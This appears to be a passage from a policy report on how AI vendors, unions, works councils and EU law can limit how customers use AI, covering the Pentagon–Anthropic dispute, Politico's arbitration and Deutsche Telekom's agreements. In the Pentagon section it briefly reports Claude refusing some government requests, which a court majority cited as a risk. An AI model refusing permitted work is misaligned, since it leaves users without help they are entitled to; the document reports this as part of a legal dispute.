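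Microsoft then told the ministry that it would "cease and disable" certain subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services (Crouse, 2025, *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*). The review was still going on, and Microsoft continued its other business with the ministry. Amnesty International notes that Microsoft confirmed it supplies the ministry with other products, some for military purposes.

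By then, Unit 8200 had had fifty days since the first story to move its data. It appeared to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of that story, according to a later Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions, so it isn't clear where the recordings went. Microsoft did make the unit move an enormous archive quickly and find other AI services. But Microsoft could end only its own part in the surveillance, and a customer that keeps its data can start again with another supplier.

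### The Pentagon asks for every lawful use

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. The uses it banned included mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a person deciding to.

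Both bans were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. Once the Pentagon or a contractor had deployed a Claude model, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It had roughly as little control as a developer has after an employer downloads an open-weight model, except that the Pentagon would want newer versions later.

At first the Pentagon didn't treat the bans as a danger, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in all the department's contracts for AI services.

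Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI allows things that existing law wasn't written to address.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

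The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, and within days the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

The Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and OpenAI, Google and others accepted terms like those Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the business to a rival.

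### Two laws, two courts, two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and disputes under each go to a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Buyers it covers | The Pentagon, for national-security systems | Agencies across the federal government |
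| Who might create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | Anthropic lost 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit the definition of a supply-chain risk and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticising official policy. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before being punished. Much of her reasoning rests on government conduct that doesn't fit a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the under secretary who had written the case for it emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to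 select the AI vendor of its choice". She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control and "deny" to mean declining to allow. On this reading, neither word requires bad motives, so Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse some tasks is enough to create that risk.

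Anthropic objected that it had no remote kill switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one. The judges also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

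The majority also relied on two kinds of incident, and both seem milder in Lin's account. Claude had refused some government requests, but in the example she describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an overseas operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

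Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the definition, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the law targets hostile and deceptive acts. A supplier that openly states its limits and sticks to them is neither hostile nor deceptive. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

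Her reading seems to explain the list better, because Congress had little reason to write "maliciously" if any form of control was enough. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress's words point to different threats from the ones the majority had in mind. Still, Congress wrote "any person" in this law and "an adversary" in the older one, which supports the majority.

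That difference in wording also lets both rulings stand. Each court reviewed a separate designation under a separate definition, and only the D.C. Circuit may review one made under the 2018 law. Its majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. In practice, a defence contractor may buy Claude for unrelated work but can't build it into the Pentagon's systems. The courts' findings on motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, but one court found he was punishing a critic while the other found an ordinary contract dispute.

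Both results could still be overturned. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case. In California, the government had already appealed Lin's preliminary March order to the Ninth Circuit, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026).

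### Should a supplier have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The serious argument behind this accusation is that voters choose the president and Congress decides what soldiers and spies may do, but nobody elected Amodei. If every company whose software the military uses could add its own conditions, commanders might have to ask several executives before acting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority similarly held that balancing the risks of military AI is a job for the president and the Secretary.

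The best evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto comes from the under secretary, Emil Michael. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering to loosen a ban, but a company that decides during an operation whether the military may proceed has something like a veto.

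Anthropic's defenders reply that a supplier may choose what it sells. The company's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government didn't have to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Refusing to supply a tool for autonomous weapons doesn't stop the Pentagon from building them with another company's tool. A supplier may also know better than its customer where the product fails, and it can set limits without trying to run the customer's operations, as a crane maker does when it sets a maximum load.

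The crane comparison works for autonomous weapons, where Amodei mostly objected that Claude would make mistakes. It works less well for surveillance. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it would presumably have objected to a perfectly accurate system too. That objection is a judgment about rights, which courts and legislators usually make. But "lawful" can be a weak standard when the law is older than the technology, and a company has to decide what to sell before Congress updates the law.

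A limit is easiest to defend if the customer agreed to it before buying and could have bought from another supplier. It is much harder to defend if the supplier adds it once the customer depends on the product. Anthropic's two bans meet both conditions for a defensible limit, since the Pentagon had accepted them in 2025 and had other vendors to choose from. Microsoft's terms also banned mass surveillance in advance, although Microsoft alone decided whether its customer had broken them.

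When customers have many alternatives, a developer's limits are legitimate but rather ineffective. The customers can't complain that the developer is dictating to them, but they can also ignore the limits. If only one company could supply the tool, its limits would bind everyone, but its executives would have a kind of power that is hard to justify in a democracy.

The democratic argument for deferring to the customer is weak when the customer is a private employer. Call-centre workers don't elect their manager, so a vendor that forbids punishing them for rejecting the tool's suggestions isn't overriding a democratic decision. But the vendor is also unelected, and it can drop the rule, as Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

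### Detection, dependence and rival suppliers

Both developers had trouble seeing how their customers used their products. Microsoft relied on journalists with sources in Israeli intelligence to find out, and Anthropic could not see any of the Pentagon's prompts. A vendor has much the same problem when a supervisor tells agents to accept every suggestion, and reporters are less likely to uncover it.

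The customer's dependence on the product also matters. The Pentagon called Claude an unacceptable risk but gave itself six months to replace it, so switching was clearly not easy. Anthropic couldn't use this dependence to enforce its limits, because it had no way to switch off a deployed model. A vendor that runs its assistant on its own servers can suspend a call centre's access the same day.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a call centre gains $36,000 a year by punishing agents who reject suggestions, although its contract with the vendor forbids this. Moving to another vendor would cost it $60,000 in set-up, retraining and slower work. If the vendor were certain to find out within the year and suspend the account, the call centre would do better to obey. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the expected cost of breaking the rule is $6,000, well below the $36,000 gain. The chance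 of being caught and suspended would have to exceed 60 per cent to deter the call centre.

Suppose a rival with no such rule offers to handle the move, and the cost falls to $20,000. The call centre would no longer be deterred, even if it were certain to be caught. Unit 8200 apparently had somewhere else to take its recordings within days, and the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours. The threat to suspend service therefore works best against a customer that can't easily leave, and only if the vendor is likely to notice the breach and is willing to lose the revenue.

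Most of what happened to Anthropic afterwards wouldn't happen to a developer selling to an ordinary employer. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the $200 million contract was worth. A bank that dislikes its vendor's terms can cancel its seats and perhaps complain to other banks. It can't declare the vendor a national-security risk, order other companies to stop dealing with it or threaten to compel it to supply the product. A court wouldn't defer to the bank on national security, either. An ordinary vendor risks losing the customer, which would hurt a small company but shouldn't ruin a large one.

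But government agencies are also employers, and the 2018 law covers purchases across the federal government. An agency head would have to find that excluding a vendor was necessary to protect national security. That would be hard to justify if the vendor had only limited how supervisors may treat staff, but a vendor may not want to take the risk. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the decision creates uncertainty for commercial technology firms seeking national-security work. A company that sells the same assistant to call centres and to the Pentagon might decide that its standard contract is safer without unusual limits, including any that protect workers.

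## Can agreements with workers bind the employer?

A vendor can write protections for call-centre agents into its sales contract, but it can't see breaches itself and is reluctant to punish a customer it wants to keep. A union is better placed to detect breaches and act on them. Its members know whether a supervisor penalises them for rejecting the software's suggestions. A collective agreement, the contract between a union and an employer, also binds the company that sets the targets, while a software licence may bind only the integrator that pays for the model.

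The union can also enforce the agreement routinely by filing a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken a term. If the two sides can't settle it, many American agreements let the union go to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both sides have agreed in advance to accept. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), whose members include call-centre staff, journalists and game testers, argues in *It's in Your Contract* that its AI clauses bind employers because of this "power to grieve, arbitrate, and enforce". An arbitrator can usually order an employer to undo what it did, so the union doesn't have to show that the breach cost it money, as a vendor might have to.

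### Microsoft's principles in a union contract

Microsoft, an AI developer, owns ZeniMax, which makes video games such as *Fallout* and *The Elder Scrolls*. In January 2023, about 300 ZeniMax quality assurance workers, who test games for faults, formed Microsoft's first certified union in the United States. Microsoft stayed neutral. It had announced a friendlier policy towards unions in 2022, while seeking regulators' approval to buy another games company.

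That December the union and the company reached a tentative agreement on AI, which covered 376 workers. A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2023) quotes its stated goal, that "tools and technologies benefit rather than harm workers". The company must tell the union whenever AI or other automation "may impact work performed" by its members, and negotiate over the impact if the union asks. CODE-CWA, the union's campaign to organise tech and game workers, adds that the company committed to using AI to augment people's ingenuity and abilities.

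Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* describes this as a requirement that AI support workers and not replace them, but the quoted wording is weaker. A duty to negotiate over a tool's impact doesn't require the employer to get the union's consent, and the negotiation could end in severance pay. If Microsoft built software that tested games overnight, the union could press for retraining or transfers. To stop the software, the union would probably have to persuade an arbitrator that replacing testers counts as harming them.

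The agreement also includes Microsoft's six AI principles, which had previously been only a public statement by the company. They commit it to AI that is fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent and accountable. CWA's president, Claude Cummings Jr., said that in an enforceable contract "Microsoft is bound to follow through". That is formally true, since the union can file a grievance if Microsoft breaks a principle. But the text has no detailed standards, so an arbitrator would have to work out what a promise to "empower everyone" requires of a company that has automated half a tester's job. The duty to notify the union is much easier to enforce, because an arbitrator would only have to decide whether Microsoft gave notice.

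These terms come from the tentative agreement. The workers ratified their full contract in June 2025, and Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* (2025) reports that it includes protections on AI, though the final wording may differ from the tentative terms. CWA District 2-13's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard* reports a third contract at a Microsoft studio, with AI rules for over 60 testers. Microsoft made all these promises to its own staff, so a call centre that buys Microsoft's AI products doesn't take on a duty to notify its agents or bargain with them.

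### Two tools at Politico

The best test of such a clause so far was at the news site Politico. Most of the published detail comes from the journalists' union, part of the NewsGuild, but management accepted the outcome.

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first contract in 2024. The contract requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing an AI tool that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Any AI used in newsgathering must also follow Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

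Politico then launched two tools without notice. "Live Summaries" wrote running coverage of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024, and its text appeared near the top of the homepage without an editor's review. The Capitol AI Report-Builder generated 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to journalists' articles. Neither tool helped journalists write. The union alleged in Talking Biz News that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars, and that Politico removed errors quietly instead of publishing corrections.

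The union first filed grievances that August. Politico used Live Summaries again at the vice-presidential debate in October, and the dispute went to arbitration. On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico's use of both tools had broken the contract. Politico had given the union no notice or chance to bargain, and had published the text without human oversight. He wrote that AI, "as used in these instances", could not yet match people's accuracy and reliability.

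The two sides spent the following months negotiating a remedy. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that Politico agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries.

No usage policy discussed earlier has produced a result like this for a group of workers. But this breach was unusually easy to prove, because anyone could read the summaries on the homepage. A supervisor who privately pressures agents to accept suggestions leaves much less evidence. The ruling also came 15 months after the first grievance. And because the clause doesn't ban AI, Politico might have been free to launch the summaries if it had given notice, bargained honestly and put an editor in charge of them.

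The case also did not settle how many journalists Politico employs. In its press releases, the union said it represented over 270 of them in December 2025 and over 225 after the remedy, but it did not explain the drop.

Other newsrooms have gone further. The NewsGuild's president told Axios that the union has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. Some of these contracts forbid AI-driven job cuts or let only working journalists use generative AI, according to Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, a policy paper by the Cornell researcher Virginia Doellgast and CWA's research director, Nell Geiser.

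### What Hollywood's writers kept and added

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, won AI terms in 2023 that come close to guaranteeing assistive use. Its members ratified a new agreement in April 2026, with just over 90 per cent in favour. According to the WGA's summary, the 2023 provisions remain unchanged unless the new agreement amends them.

| Subject | 2023 agreement | Agreement in force since 2 May 2026 |
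|---|---|---|
| Using AI to write | Writers control whether and how they use it | Same |
| AI-generated material | Studios must disclose it, and can't use it to dilute a writer's credit | Same |
| Training AI on scripts | The Guild may challenge it | Studios must also give written notice if they license scripts for training, and the Guild may ask to discuss payment |
| End of term | 1 May 2026 | 1 May 2030 |

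The addition, which Screen Daily describes, addresses people's work being used to train their replacement, but it is a modest step. A studio that licenses a thousand scripts has to write to the Guild, which can then ask for a discussion. The addition doesn't include a right to be paid or to refuse.

Unlike a single company's contract, the agreement binds many competing studios to the same rules, because the Guild bargains with their joint body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers. A studio that lets writers refuse AI doesn't have to worry that a rival under the same agreement will force its writers to use it. Vendors and employers acting alone don't have that assurance.

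### A call-centre assistant at Deutsche Telekom

In Germany, a company's employees can elect a works council, which is separate from the union and has legal powers. Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI through employee participation*, distinguish three of these powers. The employer may have to inform the council about a decision, or may have to consult the council but doesn't have to follow its advice. On some subjects the council has co-determination, which means the employer can't go ahead without the council's agreement.

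Co-determination covers technology that an employer might use to monitor staff's behaviour or performance. A call-centre assistant that logs each agent's edits would probably qualify, even if managers promised never to open the log. An employer that wanted to enforce an 80 per cent acceptance target would therefore need the works council's agreement to the logging. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, says companies must also agree with the council on clear rules for how staff use AI tools. Otherwise, they risk an injunction or proceedings before a conciliation committee. The employer must also pay for an expert if the council needs help assessing an AI system.

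None of this lets councils veto decisions about staff numbers. Haipeter and colleagues report that councils have often won limits on performance monitoring while accepting the savings from new technology as the basis for a compromise.

The works councils at Deutsche Telekom, the country's largest telecoms company, have used these powers more fully than most. Doellgast and Geiser describe the main agreements:

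- Management consults the works council before it buys new technology, and the two sides decide together whether to prohibit the tool or negotiate over it.
- Supervisors may get performance figures only for groups of at least five people. Workers can see their own figures and choose whether to share them, and team leaders may not ask.
- Automation should first reduce subcontracting, under an agreement from 2010.

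The ban on asking gives a supervisor a reason not to seek the figures at the next pay review, which software that left the data with workers could not do. The minimum of five also prevents anyone from working out an absent colleague's figure by comparing a five-person team's average with and without that person, because no average would be available for the other four. That comparison would still work on a team of six.

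Deutsche Telekom's management and group works council agreed on rules for AI in October 2022, in the *KI Manifest* (2022). Under it, people must make any personnel decision that significantly affects an employee, and employees must know when they are dealing with a machine. The company may not use AI to analyse or influence their emotions. A later pilot agreement on AI in personnel management specifies which criteria the software may use, according to Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (2025).

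The council also sorts AI systems into five levels by the harm they could do. A system that reduces an employee's freedom to decide is at level two, where management has to assess the risks and be open about them. One that could monitor performance and affect pay is at level five, and management can't introduce it without the council's consent. The council thus has the most power over surveillance and less over who makes the decisions, even though the latter determines whether a tool is assistive.

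The result in the call centres still looks a lot like assistive use. Deutsche Telekom's agents could choose whether and how to use an assistant that looked up information during calls. Most chose to use it and helped correct its mistakes. The company resembles the first of the four invented employers, and its agreement makes it hard for a manager to start scoring individuals, as the second employer does.

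### How good is the German evidence?

Managers told the researchers that service-quality scores rose and fewer customers had to call back about the same problem. Worker representatives kept well-paid jobs inside the company, with protection against dismissal. These results are encouraging, but they come from case studies, which can show how an agreement worked but not what would have happened without it.

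Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady compared contact centres at two similar telecoms companies, one in Germany and one in Norway, in *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2022). Haipeter and colleagues studied Deutsche Telekom's agreements and interviewed members of its works council, who may view the agreements favourably because they negotiated them. Haipeter's team chose the company partly because its council was so active. Nearly 80 per cent of the company's staff belong to a union, and the German government owned almost 32 per cent of its shares in 2022. Workers at a call-centre contractor without high union membership or state ownership could have the same legal rights but gain much less from them.

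Deutsche Telekom had more than 90,000 employees in Germany in 2022, and just over 79,000 according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's 2025 report. Neither source gives a cause for the difference, and the two may count employees differently. A company can also protect the jobs of all current employees and still shrink by not replacing those who retire.

Surveys of German managers and works councils in 2024 and 2025 cover more companies. In *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that only a minority were using productivity gains from AI to cut staff. More often they aimed to improve quality, reduce errors or cut overtime. This fits the idea that works councils steer employers towards assistive uses of AI, but employers might have done the same without them, at least at first. The Oxford Internet Institute has begun a project on this question, and *Worker Voice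 and AI Adoption* calls the subject "largely unstudied".

Even in Germany, many councils do little of this. Haipeter and colleagues review research showing that most react to technology after management has chosen it, especially in smaller companies, where council members lack time and technical knowledge. When Norway's union couldn't agree with management about surveillance software and recordings of workers' screens, it complained to the data protection authority, which ruled the monitoring unlawful. According to Doellgast, quoted in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* (Greco, 2023), this brought management back to negotiations. The ruling also protected people not covered by any agreement, which a German works council can't do.

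### Who has no agreement

Most workers in the United States have no union representation. McNicholas, Poydock and Shierholz calculate that unions represented 16.5 million workers, or 11.2 per cent, in 2025. Axios reports that the share was 4.4 per cent in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent in finance. This helps explain why the Meta and Amazon employees who objected to AI in their own offices relied on petitions and open letters.

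An agreement with workers may not include a useful clause on technology. A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed over 500 union contracts for an inventory of technology clauses and included provisions from just over 175 of them, according to DAIR's *Contract Language* page.

The timing of notice matters as much as the wording of the agreement. ZeniMax must give notice if AI may affect the work, and Politico's notice period is measured from a tool's introduction. An employer could sign a three-year licence in January, notify the union in March and launch the tool in May. That would comply with a 60-day clause, but the employer would already owe the vendor the money whatever the union thought, which would give it a strong reason not to listen. A longer notice period helps a little. Caesars Entertainment must give its Las Vegas hotel and casino workers six months' notice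 of AI or robots, according to Bloomberg Law. Of the agreements described here, only Deutsche Telekom's clearly involves workers before the purchase.

Agreements also expire. The delivery company UPS has agreed not to introduce technology that would eliminate significant parts of its workforce, but only until 2028. Hollywood's writers will have to defend their terms again in 2030. By then AI may be able to do more of their work, and a strike threatens an employer less when it has an alternative to its workers.

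An employer can sometimes avoid an agreement before it expires by moving the work to a contractor. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) concludes that bargaining over AI works better where something limits employers' ability to do this. ZeniMax's union added 77 contract workers to its membership. Film and television crews have a contract that bars studios from outsourcing AI work to non-union labour.

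Deutsche Telekom's rule that automation should first replace subcontracted work protects its own employees by shifting job losses to contractors' workers. If a company under this rule had 100 agents of its own and 30 at a contractor, and software removed a fifth of the work, all 26 lost jobs would be at the contractor. The employees' representatives could truthfully report that none of their members had lost a job to AI.

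Contract workers can still resist, but they may have to rely on protest and outside support rather than a contract. In December 2023 KB Bank in South Korea planned to drop two of the five firms that ran its call centres, and 240 people would have lost their jobs. The agents' union blamed AI chatbots, which it linked to a 30 per cent fall in customer contacts. The bank didn't employ the agents, but they pitched tents outside its offices and won support from the press, politicians and the union of the bank's regular staff, and the bank kept both firms. The union then began campaigning for the bank to employ the agents directly.

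### What does sixty days' notice cost?

Employers' main objection is that bargaining moves more slowly than AI. After the ruling, Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff that "the media landscape is shifting as we speak, and we must adapt quickly". They also cited new competition from technology companies for their readers' attention, in a statement that Ponsford (2025) printed in full in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, makes a related case about legislation in *Quality Jobs Act* (2026), urging the EU to put simpler rules and competitiveness first.

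Delay can cost the employer money. The call centre in the earlier example would save $30,880 a month by using software to reduce its staff from 100 to 80. Sixty days' notice would postpone about $62,000 of that saving, and six months' notice about $185,000. An employer whose rivals have no union would bear this cost alone. It might also have to ask again whenever the vendor added a feature, which vendors often do.

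But much of what the employer saves here is pay that the agents lose, so the delay isn't purely a waste. Skipping the negotiation can also be expensive. Politico built or bought two products, defended them for over a year and then withdrew both. Doellgast and Geiser argue that early consultation spared Deutsche Telekom the risk of paying for a costly system that its works council would then oppose.

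Deutsche Telekom has also partly solved the problem of constant updates. The works council used to negotiate a separate agreement for each digital tool. Now management and the council keep a profile of each system under a general agreement and renegotiate only if a review finds a need to, so harmless updates can go through quickly. If there are signs that managers are using a system in a way the agreement doesn't allow, the council can demand an unscheduled check.

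### What a developer could tell the workers

A developer can't sign a collective agreement for its customer, but it can make a good one easier to negotiate. The vendor already knows whether its AI system can collect personal data, but Haipeter and colleagues note that a works council can often find this out only after the purchase.

Before the sale, the vendor of a call-centre assistant could give worker representatives a short, accurate list of what the software records about each agent, who can see those records, which automatic modes exist and what an administrator can change without telling anyone. Deutsche Telekom's AI agreement already entitles the works council to early information about a system's data sources, its model, the plans for checking its quality and what happens in an emergency, so a vendor could prepare much of this once and reuse it. A trial account would be even better,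 because agents may notice uses the sales team never thought of. The UTOPIA project's designers relied on the same kind of knowledge when they tried out mock-ups with graphic workers.

After the sale, the vendor could notify the employer and the worker representatives at the same time about new functions. It could also let the two sides lock a setting together, so that an administrator would need approval from both to switch on automatic replies or individual scores. The employer could still move to another product, but it could no longer change the agreed use by quietly changing a setting.

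Some vendors would have a commercial reason to give workers' representatives clear documents about what a tool can record. In Germany, a buyer may be unable to start using a tool until its works council agrees, so clear documents could get the vendor paid sooner. Elsewhere, a manager might prefer a supplier that talks only to managers. In December 2023, Microsoft formed a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, partly to bring workers' views into AI development. The partnership doesn't oblige Microsoft to tell a customer's union what a particular product can record.

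All of this depends on workers having a representative whom the vendor can inform. In a call centre with no union or works council, the vendor could still publish its list of functions, but an agent who objected to one would have to raise it alone with the manager who had chosen to switch it on.

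## Can law hold an employer to a tool's intended purpose?

A law can protect call-centre agents without a union or works council, and Henderson and Lemley prefer legislation to restrictions written by developers. The European Union and California have passed laws on how employers may use AI to judge their staff, but the main duties don't begin until 2027. An American job applicant is suing the vendor whose software screened him, rather than the employers that rejected him.

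### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the "provider", which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, from the "deployer", which uses it. In a workplace, these are usually the vendor and the employer. Most of their duties under the Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, these include systems for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks by individual behaviour or traits, and evaluating workers' performance.

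Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so software that ranks staff for dismissal is high-risk even if a manager makes every decision.

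Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight. Article 14, in the European Commission's online text, also requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

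Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an employer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, if it controls them, and tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, published by the Austrian regulator, describes how anyone seriously harmed by a resulting decision can demand a clear explanation under Article 86. The Act doesn't give workers a right to refuse the system, but it lets national laws and collective agreements go further, as German law does by giving powers to works councils.

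These rules protect call-centre agents when an employer uses software to evaluate them, but not when the software is meant to assist them. Software that only suggests replies does not evaluate them, so it would generally not be high-risk, even if the employer later let it answer customers alone.

The guidelines do distinguish between employers like the first two in the invented call-centre example. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) collects examples in which a tool that recommends delivery areas to couriers is not high-risk if nobody penalises them for ignoring it, but a system that marks workers down for declining tasks can be. But an employer could count rejected suggestions with an ordinary spreadsheet, which may not be an AI system.

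### A scheduling assistant that selects people for dismissal

Suppose a vendor sells an employer an AI scheduling assistant that fills shifts according to workers' availability, their qualifications and legal rest periods. Its documents describe no other use, so it is presumably not high-risk. A year later, the employer decides to cut 20 of its 100 workers. It has the assistant rank them by how often they were late or refused a shift, and dismisses the 20 with the worst records.

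Under Article 25, an employer takes over the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The call centre would have to manage the risks, write technical documentation, register the system and carry out a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements). Providers of employment systems do this check themselves, so the call centre would certify software it hadn't built. If it ignored these duties, it could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

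The vendor would no longer count as the provider of that system. It would normally have to give the employer documentation, information about known failures and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Without that help, an employer would struggle to complete the assessment and might drop the plan. The Act therefore comes fairly close to holding the employer to the intended purpose, but it does this by making a new purpose burdensome, not by forbidding it.

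The employer may still avoid this rule, however, because the Act also recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose. The call centre could argue that it misused the scheduler without modifying its purpose, since only the vendor's documents define that purpose and they hadn't changed. The scheduler would therefore never have become high-risk. A court might well reject this argument, because accepting it would mean the rule rarely applied. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, treats repurposing a system for a high-risk area as enough for the rule to apply. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

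Oddly, the employer might have lighter duties if it had bought a more intrusive scheduler. A scheduler that allocates shifts by punctuality or customer ratings is high-risk from the start, and the rule on modified purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The employer would become the provider only if it substantially modified the system, and it could argue that reading an existing report does not modify it. It would still breach its duty to follow the instructions, but it would probably not have to certify anything.

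### What the 2026 amendment changed

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed them. National Law Review gives the new date for employment systems as 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

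The amendment barely changed how duties are divided between vendor and employer. Employers must still follow the instructions and appoint competent overseers. Article 25 now lists the help that a first provider owes a new one, but vendors can still opt out of giving it. The EU softened a general duty on AI literacy, so companies must support their staff's learning but needn't ensure a particular level. It also simplified registration for systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules.

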